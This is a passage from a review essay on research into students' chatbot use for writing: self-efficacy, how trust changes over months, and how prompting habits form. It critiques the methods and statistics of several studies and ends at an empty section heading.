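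The students rated their self-efficacy before the session, so their requests during it could not have affected the ratings. This supports the explanation that low confidence leads to editing requests, though months of earlier chatbot use could have lowered some students' confidence. That explanation doesn't fully explain the result from the 302 writers, whose groups began with about the same confidence. If low confidence led to editing requests there, the writers' confidence must have fallen during the session.

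Self-efficacy was almost unrelated to requests for whole essays or large parts of them. Students who considered ChatGPT more useful made more of these requests, and Jelson and colleagues suggest that motivation or time pressure may matter more than confidence. Drafting requests didn't differ across confidence trajectories in the larger study either. So a teacher can't infer from a request for a complete essay that the student doubts her ability to write one.

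One reason to be cautious about the figures is that Jelson and colleagues used a Poisson model, which assumes that the variance of the counts is about equal to their mean. Among the 25 students who mostly asked for whole texts or large parts of them, the mean was 5.28 queries and the variance was about 37. Unless the other variables explain most of this extra variation, the model's p-values are too small. Doubling the standard error for reviewing queries, a plausible correction, would leave that result just short of significance.

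Some results also changed as the study grew. In an earlier version with 70 students, Jelson and colleagues found that students with lower self-efficacy sent more planning queries and that men sent fewer queries overall. In the later version, the planning result was no longer significant, and men sent more queries. The link between low self-efficacy and reviewing queries appeared in both versions, so it is one of the more reliable findings.

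Jelson and colleagues found that students who mostly asked for help with planning or reviewing felt as much ownership of their essays as those who never used the chatbot, while those who mostly asked for whole texts felt less. But the researchers didn't measure self-efficacy again after the session, so they can't tell whether any kind of request changed it.

### Experiments that assigned the kind of help

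Song and colleagues assigned the kind of help each person received, so less confident writers couldn't choose edits for themselves. Their pilot with 13 Korean undergraduates used a 2×2 design, which independently varied whether ChatGPT helped with ideas and whether it helped with the text. They first asked the students which part of writing they prioritized, and used the answers to balance the groups.

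In a 100-minute video call, each student wrote two 30-minute argumentative essays. One was about whether recording volunteer hours undermines volunteering, and the other about whether liberty depends on law. After each essay, students rated statements about their writing from 0 to 100. The table shows how the average rating changed from the first essay to the second.

| Group | ChatGPT helped with | People | Average change | Standard deviation of changes |
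|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideation AI | Ideas | 2 | +11.1 | 16.2 |
| No AI | Nothing | 2 | +1.3 | 2.4 |
| Full AI | Ideas and text | 4 | +0.5 | 6.7 |
| Sentence AI | Text | 5 | −5.7 | 5.6 |

All five people in the sentence group became less confident. Song and colleagues suggest that these participants compared their finished drafts with ChatGPT's versions and felt worse about their own. The researchers intended the group to get sentence-level help, but most members submitted complete drafts for revision. Their requests were therefore similar to the editing requests that went with falling confidence among the 302 writers.

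These numbers support almost no conclusion. If ratings were equally likely to rise or fall, five people's ratings would all move in the same direction one time in 16. The 95% confidence interval for the sentence group's average change runs from about −12.7 to +1.3, which includes zero.

The result for the ideation group is even weaker. The group had only two people, so the average and standard deviation are enough to work out how much each one changed. The group's rise came from one student, who had a better second essay and rose by almost 23 points, while the other hardly moved. The usual formula gives a 95% interval for the average change from about −134 to +157, on a scale where nobody can change by more than 100.

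The design has other problems that a larger sample wouldn't solve:

- **No starting measurement.** Students first rated themselves after writing an essay with their assigned help. If ChatGPT's first set of edits had discouraged them, the change from the first essay to the second would miss it.
- **Ambiguous statements.** A student who left more of the grammar to ChatGPT in her second essay could honestly rate her own correcting lower without feeling any less capable.
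- **No review group.** Song and colleagues told ChatGPT not to use evaluative language, to keep praise and criticism from affecting confidence. The pilot therefore compares help with text and help with ideas, and can't test whether criticism is better for confidence than correction.

The gratitude-writing experiment in *Supporting Without Taking Over* was much larger and found no significant difference in writing self-efficacy between two kinds of AI help. The researchers randomly assigned 401 people to one of two assistants. One suggested the next words whenever the writer paused for about a second. After 20 seconds without typing, the other asked an open question, such as how a friendship had influenced the writer's hobby. People who received questions felt more strongly that the writing was their own.

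With about 200 people in each group, the experiment would probably have detected a difference of 0.3 standard deviations if most of them answered the questions, so it is evidence against a large immediate effect, at least for this kind of writing. But it didn't compare editing with reviewing either, because the assistant's questions helped people find things to say rather than assessing what they had written. The contrast was also weakened because the assistant that suggested words gave advice on request too, and some people overlooked the other assistant's questions. Few people are likely to doubt that they can thank a friend, so an argumentative essay would be a harder test.

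In *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior*, Christenson, de Langis and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 24 college students, eight per group, to write a short essay with no access, limited access or unlimited access to a chatbot. The limited group could send three prompts and received at most 100 words of general guidance each time. The chatbot used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

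| Measure | Limited access | Unlimited access |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of prompts | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Prompts for major revisions | 35% | Not reported in the text |
| Prompts for minor revisions | 20% | 36% |
| Would submit the essay as their own work | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

Both groups asked most often for help with ideas and arguments. After that, students with limited access tended to ask for larger revisions, while students with unlimited access asked for more small ones. Someone with three prompts is unlikely to use one on a synonym, so a request can reflect the limit on prompts as well as the writer's confidence.

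The differences again involve very few people and prompts. The limited group sent about 20 prompts, so 20% is about four prompts. If access made no difference to whether students would submit their essays as their own, a gap of five against two or larger would still occur by chance about 30% of the time. Christenson and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and present their results as a pilot.

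The study also varied the amount and kind of help together. The limited group might have felt more ownership because they had fewer prompts, because the replies were shorter, or because the chatbot gave guidance instead of text. The study didn't measure self-efficacy. A student might submit an essay as her own and still doubt that she could write the next one alone, or hesitate to submit it only because she worries about breaking a rule.

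### An experiment that would decide the matter

To find out whether edits lower confidence, researchers would need to randomly assign people to edit-only help, review-only help or no AI. Everyone would write a first draft alone, so that graders could compare work done before any help. The edit-only chatbot would return a corrected version without comments. The review-only chatbot would identify and explain problems without supplying replacement sentences. Researchers would have to check that the replies followed these rules.

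The group without AI is necessary because a gap between the other two groups could arise from edits lowering confidence, reviews raising it, or both. Comparing each of those groups with the group without AI would distinguish these possibilities.

After four or five weekly sessions, everyone would write a final essay alone. This should happen at least a week after the last session with AI, so that the result doesn't just reflect annoyance at suddenly losing the tool. Before starting the essay, they would read the topic and rate how confident they were of writing it without AI. They would also give the same kind of rating before the first session. Graders who didn't know which group each writer was in would score the essays.

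If edits lower confidence, the edit-only group should finish less confident than the group without AI. If low confidence or weak drafts explain the original association, the groups should finish about equally confident, because random assignment spreads writers with low confidence and weak drafts evenly between them.

To tell those two explanations apart, researchers would need one more session, in which everyone could choose between edits and reviews. They could then see whether people choose edits after their confidence drops, even when their drafts are as good as other people's.

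Such an experiment would have to be much larger than the pilots. In the study by Song and colleagues, changes in confidence within groups had a combined standard deviation of about 7.7 points. If they varied as much here, researchers would need about 100 people per group, plus extra to allow for dropouts, to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference between two groups.

One drawback of assigning the help is that receiving a review differs from deciding to ask for one. Dana might gain confidence partly because she chose to expose her conclusion to criticism and found she could handle it. Someone who wanted a correction and got criticism might only be frustrated, or might paste the paragraph into another chatbot. A study could ask people which help they prefer and then assign it at random, which would show whether reviews help only the writers who want them.

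## How trust changes over weeks and months

The 302 essay writers came to trust the chatbot slightly more over half an hour. It is harder to say how trust changes over a term or a year, when a regular user reads hundreds of replies, some of them wrong, and the company may replace the model more than once.

There are two main views of how trust develops. In the accumulation account, each satisfactory reply raises trust a little, as in the model by Mayer and colleagues. Fluent prose nearly always looks satisfactory, so trust should rise even if some replies are wrong. In the selectivity account, people find errors as they give the chatbot more varied and difficult work, and learn to trust it for some tasks but not for others. After a year, Dana might let it shorten a paragraph but look up every reference it gives her.

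An average trust score is a poor way to tell the accounts apart. If Dana's trust in the chatbot's editing rises from 4 to 6 while her trust in its references falls from 4 to 2, her average stays at 4, and a survey with one general question might record no change. Evidence of selective trust is more likely to appear in differences between tasks, or between people who have encountered errors and people who haven't.

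### Five days of advice from a chatbot

The best evidence for accumulation concerns relationship advice, not writing. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) analysed 992 people who talked to a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. To test whether personalisation affects how people see a chatbot, the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions. One version received summaries of the person's earlier conversations, another a summary of a long questionnaire about the person, and the third no personal information.

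Participants rated the chatbot after every session. The table shows the average changes with the version that wasn't personalised.

| Rating | Change per session | Change from first to fifth session |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | +0.14 | +0.56 |
| Usefulness | +0.14 | +0.56 |
| Willingness to take its advice | +0.08 | +0.32 |
| Appropriateness of its replies | −0.001 | 0.00 |

Perceived competence and usefulness rose at about the same rate with all three versions, so personalisation doesn't explain the increase. Perceived competence is close to the ability part of trust, but the researchers didn't measure trust itself.

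Akbulut and colleagues plausibly attribute the increase to repeated exposure, but everyone had five sessions, so they randomised the version of the chatbot and not the amount of exposure. The topic also changed each day. On the first day, participants drew up a "blueprint" for a future relationship, and on the third they explored their boundaries with a particular person. If everyone took the topics in the same order, the increase may have occurred because the later topics were easier to give useful advice about. Reversing the order for half of the participants would have tested this.

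The flat appropriateness ratings are some evidence that people weren't just rating everything higher each day, unless those ratings were already near the top of the scale. Dropout probably doesn't explain the rise in perceived competence either. Of the 1,107 people who finished the first session, 108 didn't finish the fifth, and Akbulut and colleagues analysed only people who completed all five. For the leavers to cancel out the rise, their ratings would have had to fall by about five points each.

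A more important limitation is that people rarely find out whether relationship advice was wrong, especially within five days. If the chatbot tells Dana to be frank with a friend and the friend takes it badly, Dana may not know whether the advice was poor or the friend was having a bad day. The study is therefore good evidence of what happens to perceived competence when people receive fluent replies but little feedback on their accuracy.

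### Programming students who met the errors

Programmers get much clearer feedback. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (Shah, Porter and colleagues, 2025) studied 71 computer science students at the University of California, San Diego, about half of whom had never used GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant. The students completed a survey before and after an 80-minute lecture, in which the instructor explained how language models work and demonstrated Copilot, and the students used it for 13 minutes. They completed the survey again after a 10-day project, in which they used Copilot to add a feature to an existing program of about 23,500 lines.

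| Period | Trusted Copilot more | No change | Trusted Copilot less |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the lecture | 49.3% (35 students) | 33.8% (24) | 16.9% (12) |
| During the project | 39.4% (28) | 23.9% (17) | 36.6% (26) |

The project figures measure change since the project began, so they don't show that trust ended lower than it started. Even during the project, slightly more students gained trust than lost it. The larger change was that students' reactions diverged. Of the 35 whose trust had risen during the lecture, 17 said it rose again during the project, 14 said it fell, and four reported no change.

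Among the 26 students who lost trust during the project, 14 mentioned incorrect code and eight mentioned Copilot's failure to find the right part of the program. One wrote that Copilot designed the feature well enough but "can't handle the edge cases". More than half of the students who lost trust said that Copilot needs a competent programmer to do some of the work by hand, but so did 29% of those who gained trust. People can evidently react to the same discovery in opposite ways, perhaps because they expected different things.

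Students also rated six statements about trust on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating for every statement rose a little during the project, including general trust in Copilot, which went from 3.08 to 3.15. The only statistically significant rise was in agreement that Copilot's output is as good as a highly competent person's. The ratings fit accumulation better than the percentages do. Both can be accurate if the students who gained trust changed more than those who lost it, or if some students misremembered how much they had trusted Copilot ten days earlier.

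Two of the six statements help distinguish between the accounts. Students' agreement that they knew what Copilot would do next time rose from 2.59 before the lecture to 3.83 after the project. Their agreement that they believed its output even when unsure it was correct rose only from 2.42 to 2.55. The students thought they could predict Copilot much better but were hardly more willing to believe it when unsure, as one would expect if they were becoming selective.

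The project was harder than the lecture as well as longer, and the instructor's demonstrations may have sounded like an endorsement, although they included some of Copilot's mistakes. A hard project on the first day might have divided the students just as much. Shah and colleagues report a significant difference between the two periods (p = .03), but their test assumes two separate groups of students. The same 71 people answered both times, so the p-value isn't reliable.

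### Why writers may find fewer errors

The Copilot results may not transfer to writing, because code often fails visibly. If Copilot adds a menu option in the wrong place, the option doesn't appear when the student runs the program. A writer can't test an essay this way, so she could accept errors for months without noticing them. Her trust could grow over a period in which a programmer would become selective about which suggestions to trust.

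Writers do discover some errors. For *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, Bouyzourn and Birch (2025) interviewed four students at the University of Edinburgh about how they came to trust or distrust it. One had begun to rely on ChatGPT for gathering information, then looked up its references and found that they didn't exist. Another, who studied modern languages, said its writing "sounds great if you skim it". She liked its fluency at first but gradually noticed that the text repeated the same sentence structures and had little substance.

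These students learned from different kinds of evidence. Anyone who looks up an invented reference can find out that it's fake, but repetitive phrasing only becomes noticeable after reading many replies. Someone who checks references may become selective about what they trust within a week, while someone who only reads the text may need months and may never notice the factual errors. Four interviews are too few to show how common either experience is.

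People's descriptions of their own checking aren't reliable either. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study of how people deal with false statements by chatbots, some participants who said they verified the output completely had accepted summaries uncritically. A survey in which writers report growing more careful would therefore be weak evidence of selectivity unless it also recorded what they checked.

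### Trust can rise and fall at the same time

People can also trust a chatbot in one respect and distrust it in another. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German technical university three times over about six months for *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*. The study was about problem-solving in general, and by the third survey every respondent was using ChatGPT.

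| Question | Wave 1 (21 people) | Wave 2 (36 people) | Wave 3 (23 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of AI, from 1 to 8 | 4.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Safety of data, from 1 to 8 | 5.9 | 5.5 | 4.9 |
| Private use is not cheating | 76.2% | 83.3% | 65.2% |
| Professional use is not cheating | 57.1% | 69.4% | 69.6% |
| Use for an academic thesis is cheating | 66.7% | 38.9% | 69.6% |

Ratings of reliability rose while ratings of data safety fell, and opinions about cheating depended on the setting. A single question about trust would have mixed these judgments together. Over the same period, the share of people who used AI daily rose from 52.4% to 95.7%, so growing doubts about data safety evidently didn't stop this group from using AI.

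The trends are uncertain because people left and joined between waves. The fall from 66.7% to 38.9% for academic theses could reflect this turnover rather than a change of opinion. Both percentages represent 14 people, but the number who answered had grown by 15, and the proportion of students among them had risen from 43% to 61%. Hümmer and colleagues ran no significance tests. In a rough calculation that treats the waves as separate groups, the rise in reliability from the first wave to the third is borderline significant, and the fall in data safety could easily be due to chance.

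In a larger survey, trust fell and then recovered. Zhang (2026), in *From “usefulness” to “dependence”*, followed 524 undergraduates at three Chinese universities and asked them every six months to rate trust, usefulness and concerns from 1 to 7.

| Average rating | June 2024 | December 2024 | June 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 4.38 | 3.96 | 3.92 | 4.49 |
| Usefulness | 5.24 | 4.12 | 4.14 | 4.65 |
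| Technology concerns | 6.08 | 5.46 | 4.71 | 4.02 |
| Ethical concerns | 5.36 | 4.17 | 4.18 | 5.28 |

Neither account fully explains how trust changed. Simple accumulation wouldn't produce a fall in the first six months. Selectivity might, if students met errors in that time, but it doesn't obviously predict a return to slightly above the starting level. Zhang suggests that students first corrected an inflated impression and then built more stable trust through experience. Students could also have trusted AI more by December 2025 because it had improved.

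Two oddities make the survey less convincing than its size suggests. All 524 students reportedly completed all four waves, which would be very unusual over 18 months. Students with more technology concerns also tended to trust AI more (a correlation of 0.35), although the questions used to measure those concerns were about inaccurate content, misleading information and insecure data. Two of the three questions needed reverse scoring, so a scoring error is possible, and the steady fall in technology concerns does not deserve much weight.

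### The first year of ChatGPT

Dutch students' trust in ChatGPT did not grow during its first year. *A longitudinal study on artificial intelligence adoption* (Polyportis, 2024) surveyed 222 of them twice, eight months apart. The journal received the paper in October 2023, so the first survey must have taken place within about three months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The results are best treated as historical, since the chatbots of that year were much weaker than today's.

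| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | First survey | Eight months later |
|---|---|---|
| Use of ChatGPT for study | 3.67 | 3.05 |
| Trust | 3.84 | 3.08 |
| Feeling able and free to use it | 4.93 | 3.50 |
| Unease when using it | 2.81 | 2.34 |

Students became less uneasy about ChatGPT but also trusted it less. Familiarity can evidently make a tool feel less strange without making it seem more reliable.

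Students whose trust in ChatGPT fell further also tended to reduce their use more. Change in trust was the strongest predictor of change in use (standardised coefficient 0.386), ahead of changes in unease and in how free students felt to use ChatGPT. But the researcher measured both changes over the same eight months, so the result doesn't show whether lower trust led students to use ChatGPT less or whether something else, such as a warning from their university, reduced both. Polyportis suggests that new rules may explain why students felt less free to use it.

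Use in the first survey had a correlation of −0.25 with use in the second, which is surprising because people's habits usually persist to some extent. The figure doesn't seem to be a misprint, because it matches the reported test statistic. The other reported figures imply that trust in the two surveys was also slightly negatively correlated, at about −0.13.

This weakens the claim that a student's use of ChatGPT follows her trust in it. When people's scores hardly carry over from one survey to the next, changes in trust and use can be correlated simply because the students who trusted ChatGPT more in each survey were also using it more. This problem doesn't affect the finding that the averages declined.

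### What else changes between surveys

After a year, a person usually has both more experience and a newer chatbot, so either could explain a rise in trust. Zhang mentions a new version of DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, as one possible reason students' ratings of usefulness recovered in late 2025.

Online discussions also suggest that new models affect trust. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) used AI to classify about 230,000 Reddit posts written between November 2022 and June 2025. Posts expressing trust slightly outnumbered those expressing distrust, and the balance shifted around major model releases. Users don't always see changes as improvements. One poster complained that GPT-4 had begun to misinterpret simple prompts that had always worked.

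The posts can't show how any one person's trust developed, because different people write them each month. But personal experience was the most common reason people gave for their trust or distrust, so it matters which model they had used. Researchers could separate experience from model updates by adding new users at every wave. If people who started in May trusted the May model as much as people who had used chatbots since October, the model would explain changes in trust better than experience would.

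Dropout can make average trust rise even if nobody's opinion changes. Suppose seven students rate their trust at 5 and three rate it at 2, for an average of 4.1. If the three distrustful students stop answering, the average becomes 5. Researchers can prevent this by analysing only people who answered every time, as Polyportis did, but their results then describe only those people. Of the 355 eligible students in the first Dutch survey, 133 were missing from the final analysis. If the missing students were more disappointed than those who stayed, trust fell further than the published averages show.

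Low scores also tend to rise by themselves, an effect that statisticians call regression to the mean. Some people give a low rating because they really distrust the chatbot, and others because it has just annoyed them. The annoyed people will probably give a more typical rating next time. If the average and spread of ratings stay the same, the expected second rating is:

expected second rating = average + correlation × (first rating − average)

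Suppose average trust is 4.4 and the correlation between waves is 0.5, near the top of the range Zhang reports for trust. If a student first rates her trust at 2.4, her expected next rating is 4.4 + 0.5 × (2.4 − 4.4) = 3.4, a full point higher, although average trust hasn't changed.

Regression to the mean matters most when researchers single out people who began with low trust, such as the essay writers whose trust rose within the session. It is a weaker explanation for a change in a whole sample's average, because people who began unusually high tend to fall by about as much as those who began unusually low rise. Zhang lists it as a possible reason why trust finished above its starting level, but that would apply only if the whole group happened to start unusually low.

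Controlled studies of people and AI typically last only weeks, and participants may behave differently because they know researchers are recording them, according to *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). Field studies can last longer, but outside events can affect the results.

Mitchell and colleagues also point out that people's goals change over months. Dana might be thinking of short seminar essays when she rates her trust in October and of her dissertation when she rates it in May. A lower rating in May could mean she trusts the chatbot less, or that she is asking more of it. The two ratings would be easier to compare if she rated her trust in the chatbot for particular tasks, such as shortening a paragraph or finding a source.

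### What a single survey leaves open

Surveys that compare users at one moment aren't affected by changes between survey waves, but they can't show how anyone's trust developed. Bouyzourn and Birch, for example, surveyed 115 Edinburgh students once, including the four they interviewed, and asked them to rate their trust in ChatGPT from 1 to 5.

| Group | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Used ChatGPT more than once a week (75 students) | 3.43 |
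| Used it once a week or less (40 students) | 2.85 |
| Said they understood large language models (46 students) | 3.06 |
| Said they didn't, or weren't sure (69 students) | 3.35 |

Frequent users trusted ChatGPT more, as we would expect if trust builds with use. But students who already trusted it may have chosen to use it more often. The gap could also appear if disappointed students cut back. Suppose ten students all start with a trust rating of 3 and use ChatGPT every day. Five discover invented references, lower their rating to 2 and mostly stop using it. In a survey, frequent users would then report more trust than infrequent users, even though nobody's trust had risen.

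The lower trust among students who said they understood language models is just as hard to interpret. Learning how the models work may have made them cautious, or cautious students may have been more interested in learning. The difference was also only just significant (p = .049), and the students reported their own understanding without being tested on it.

The Copilot study suggests that learning about language models doesn't necessarily lower trust. The instructor in San Diego spent about ten minutes of a lecture explaining how they work, and 17% of the students whose trust rose during that lecture said it was partly because they understood Copilot better. The lecture covered much else, so this doesn't establish that the explanation raised their trust. But the students were reporting changes in their own trust, whereas the Edinburgh survey compared different people.

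## How prompting habits form and change with experience

Months of use could change how people prompt as well as how much they trust the replies. People may learn what works and ask for it more often, or they may settle early, trying a few things in their first sessions and sticking with one that works well enough. The difference matters because editing requests were associated with falling confidence among the 302 essay writers. A student who starts by having every paragraph rewritten may later discover that criticism is more useful, but if she settles early, she may still be asking for rewrites in her final year.

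Most of the evidence comes from chat logs, stored records of real conversations. These are easier to follow if prompting is split into three parts that can change separately: the phrasing, the kind of request, and the degree of delegation, which is how much of the writing and deciding the user leaves to the chatbot. Suppose Dana types "Could you please tighten this introduction?" Her phrasing is "Could you please", and her request is for an edit. Months later, she might have dropped the "please" but still want edits. Or she might ask for as many edits as before but delegate less by specifying which sentences to cut.

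### Phrasing settles within a few sessions

Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, analysed 139,535 sessions from April 2023 to May 2024 by 7,955 users of WildChat, a research project that gave people free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 if they agreed to share their conversations. The researchers took the first prompt of each session and separated the task from the phrasing around it. They used another AI model to measure how much each phrasing differed from the user's earlier ones, and counted it as new if the difference was large enough. They counted new tasks the same way.

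Two formulas closely fit the averages for the 2,032 long-term users, who had at least ten sessions spread over 15 days or more. Here, n is the number of sessions so far and ln is the natural logarithm:

different tasks ≈ 0.645 × n + 0.898

different phrasings ≈ 1.004 × ln(n + 0.768) + 0.450

| Sessions so far | Different tasks | Different phrasings |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 7.3 | 2.8 |
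| 20 | 13.8 | 3.5 |

The average user tried about two phrasings in the first five sessions and only about one more in the next 15, but brought a new kind of task to about two in three sessions. The number of phrasings grew logarithmically, so new ones kept appearing but soon became rare.

The average difference between users' phrasings also stayed about the same. If experience taught everyone the best way to phrase a prompt, that difference should have shrunk. This is only weak evidence against learning, because several phrasings may work equally well.

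Users tended to reuse words from their early sessions. Those who wrote "please" in any of their first five sessions used it in 29% of their later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. Zhu and colleagues made the same comparison for 13 words and phrases, and found that users who had written one early used it about 6 to 49 times as often later as those who hadn't. They call this priming, meaning that early use makes later use more likely. But polite people would write "please" in both early and later sessions even if the early use had no effect.

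The researchers tried to rule this out with a regression that gives each user a personal baseline. But whether someone wrote "please" early on is fixed for each user, so the regression can't separate the effect of writing it from the politeness that led the user to write it. The researchers acknowledge that they can't establish causes from the logs.

Switching to a new model may disrupt old prompting habits. Among 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their first GPT-4 prompts differed more from their last GPT-3.5 prompts than those last prompts differed from each other. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as renewed exploration. They may be right, but the same result would appear if people swapped one fixed phrasing for another, or if they saved GPT-4 for harder tasks, since the researchers also found that people phrase different tasks differently.

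These findings have two large gaps for writers. The researchers analysed only first prompts, but writers usually ask for edits and reviews in later ones. They also removed the task from each prompt before comparing phrasings, so "Could you tighten this introduction?" and "Could you criticise this introduction?" counted as the same phrasing. A writer who had switched entirely from edits to reviews would still appear to have settled into a habit.

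The data are also old. The researchers identified users by IP address, so two people who shared a connection could count as one. Many users had probably tried ChatGPT before they found WildChat, so their first recorded session wasn't their first time using a chatbot.

### Whether experienced users have learned

The best-known evidence for learning comes from *Learning curves* (Anthropic, March 2026), a study by the company that makes the chatbot Claude. It compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with more recent users, using conversations from one week in February. The longer-term users were more likely to work with Claude over several turns and much less likely to hand over a task with a single instruction. Their conversations also succeeded more often.

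| Comparison | Advantage of users with six months or more |
|---|---|
| All conversations | About 5 percentage points |
| Conversations about the same narrowly defined task | About 3 points |
| Same task, also adjusting for model, purpose and country | About 4 points |

The adjustments make it unlikely that experienced users succeed more just because they bring easier tasks. The figures for iterating and delegating, however, are unadjusted averages, and experienced users were 7 percentage points more likely to be using Claude for work. They might iterate more because work tasks, such as client reports, need more revision than personal ones, such as recipes.

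Anthropic, which sells Claude, used Claude to judge whether each conversation in its study had succeeded. Another concern is that an AI judge may reward clear requests. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) had an OpenAI model judge whether users had completed their tasks. Many of the conversations it labeled "incomplete" had no definite task, such as those where the user typed only "Hi". Two human judges agreed on only 62% of the conversations they checked. Experienced users may therefore score higher partly because they state their requests more clearly, which is a useful skill but doesn't mean they end up with better essays.

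Even if the success ratings are accurate, the users who remain after six months are not a random selection of those who joined. Suppose 100 people sign up, half of whom succeed in 80% of their conversations and half in 60%, for an average of 70%. If 30 of the less successful people quit within six months, the remaining 70 average about 74%. They outperform a similar group of newcomers by about four points, although nobody has improved. Anthropic acknowledges this problem and notes that early adopters may also have been more technical to begin with.

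The WildChat logs suggest that people who keep using the service differ from the start from those who leave, since users whose first few phrasings were more varied stayed longer. Varied prompting may have helped them get more out of the service, or curious people may both experiment more and stay longer.

Following the same people over time avoids most of these problems. Hicke and Tomlinson did this with 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, a chatbot attached to a search engine. They chose people who hadn't used it in the first three months of 2024, so most were probably new, and recorded all their conversations from April to September. They then compared the first quarter of each person's active days with the last quarter.

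Individual users changed very little. Their sentences became 6–10% longer, and the share of tasks they completed rose by 0–2%. Over the same months, the user population as a whole changed about three times as much, mainly because people who joined later behaved differently from those who joined earlier. The differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large as the changes within individuals, and heavy users already differed from light users in their first sessions.

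This study also used a company's private data, and Hicke did the work as a Microsoft intern. But a company wouldn't be keen to advertise the conclusion that users hardly improve.

So selection probably explains a good part of the advantage Anthropic found, but it may not explain all of it. Hicke and Tomlinson followed people for at most six months, and Anthropic's experienced group starts at six months. Copilot users in 2024 also mostly looked up simple facts, and there is less to learn about doing that than about getting help with a dissertation. Individual changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average.

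People can get better at prompting when someone teaches them. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) describes students who began a semester with prompts such as "Summarize this paper" and ended it by giving the chatbot context, a role and a format for the answer. The course had taught them to do this, so it isn't evidence that people learn the same things unaided.

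A prompting aid may change how people write prompts only while they are using it. In *Structured Prompts, Better Outcomes?* (2025), some students in a graduate robotics course used a version of ChatGPT with a structured form for prompts. Clear requests for code made up a larger share of their prompts than of the other students' prompts, but the difference was no longer significant in the next session, when everyone could use the ordinary version.

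### Prompts in 2023 and 2025

Ordinary ChatGPT users' prompts seem to have become less explicit over the years. If people were learning what prompting courses teach, their prompts should have become more detailed. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How to Do Things with Prompts*, compared 1,000 English prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, all from conversations that users had chosen to share publicly. For each request to do a task, they checked whether the user had named the action. For example, "Translate the song" names the action, while "Here's the song" only implies it.

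| Feature | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Action left implicit, all task requests | 37.1% | 52.0% |
| Action left implicit, first prompts only | 32.4% | 44.6% |
| Politeness or similar social wording | 16.2% | 10.9% |

Later prompts in a conversation can depend on earlier ones, as when someone types only "Try again". This dependence explains some of the implicit requests but not the overall trend, because first prompts changed in the same direction.

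Šekrst and Karlić suggest that people have come to expect ChatGPT to infer what they want. This would be a sensible kind of learning, since newer models are better at guessing. But the two samples contain different people, so, as Šekrst and Karlić acknowledge, comparing them can't show whether any individual changed. ChatGPT's audience grew enormously between 2023 and 2025, and the newcomers may write more casually. Hicke and Tomlinson found that newcomers drove most of the change among Copilot users. People may also share different kinds of conversations now than when ChatGPT was new.

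Šekrst and Karlić found the opposite trends in a preliminary sample of prompts from a Reddit community that discusses ChatGPT, so the direction may differ for users interested in prompting.

Implicit prompts matter for research on confidence because they leave the writer's request unclear. If Dana pastes in her conclusion and types nothing else, ChatGPT has to choose between correcting it and commenting on it, and may return a rewrite she didn't ask for. Park and colleagues put pasted text with no request among the prompts that fitted none of their five intentions. If such prompts become common, studies that sort prompts by intention will reveal less about what writers wanted.

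### What writers do after the first reply

Most research on chatbot logs covers every kind of use, from recipes to computer code. *Prototypical Human-AI Collaboration Behaviors from LLM-Assisted Writing in the Wild* (Mysore, Das and colleagues, 2025) covers only writing, in about 250,000 Bing Copilot sessions and 68,000 WildChat sessions from 2023 and 2024. Unlike Zhu and colleagues, the researchers studied what people typed after their first request, and they used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort these follow-ups into 11 kinds.

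The table lists the most common kinds, each found in roughly 18–30% of sessions. The examples are prompts Dana might type, and the last column gives the closest intention from the essay study.

| Follow-up | Example | Nearest intention |
|---|---|---|
| Restating or expanding the request | "I meant an essay for a general reader." | Same as the first request |
| Asking a question about the reply | "Is it normal to mention costs this early?" | Information searching or reviewing |
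| Asking for more output | "Give me five more titles." | Ideating or drafting |
| Changing the style | "Make it less formal." | Editing |
| Adding content | "Mention that my aunt drives a taxi." | Editing |

The last two rows separate requests that the essay study counted together as editing. Researchers could use these finer categories to check whether falling confidence is associated only with edits to which the writer contributes nothing.

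People's follow-up prompts varied with what they were writing. When they wanted a product name or an email subject line, they tended to ask for more options. With cover letters and other professional documents, they asked about conventions and added details of their own experience. With film scripts, they often built the text in stages.

Mysore and colleagues report that seven patterns of behaviour account for 80–85% of the variation in follow-ups. This simplifies the data only a little, because they started with just 11 kinds of follow-up and most of the seven patterns consist largely of a single kind. Follow-ups within a session therefore didn't combine into a few broad styles, such as critical editor or passive recipient. Sessions had only two follow-ups on average, which left little room for a style to emerge.

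The researchers describe users as actively refining text rather than passively accepting it. This finding is partly a result of their method, because they kept only sessions with at least one follow-up. Requiring a follow-up and English text reduced the Copilot data from 20.5 million sessions to 2.8 million, before they selected the writing sessions. The follow-up requirement excluded anyone who asked for an essay, copied it and left, which is the behaviour that people worried about overreliance most want to know about.

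They also ignored the order of the follow-ups, so they couldn't look for the back-to-back edits that were more common among writers who lost confidence. They didn't compare each writer's early and later sessions, so their results describe what writers do but not how it changes.

More recently, a Stanford University group also found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of Claude conversations and usually adapted its output instead of using it word for word, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). The conversations were from April and May 2026, covered all kinds of tasks, and were classified by Claude. They don't show what people did with a text after pasting it into a document.

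### Why the results differ

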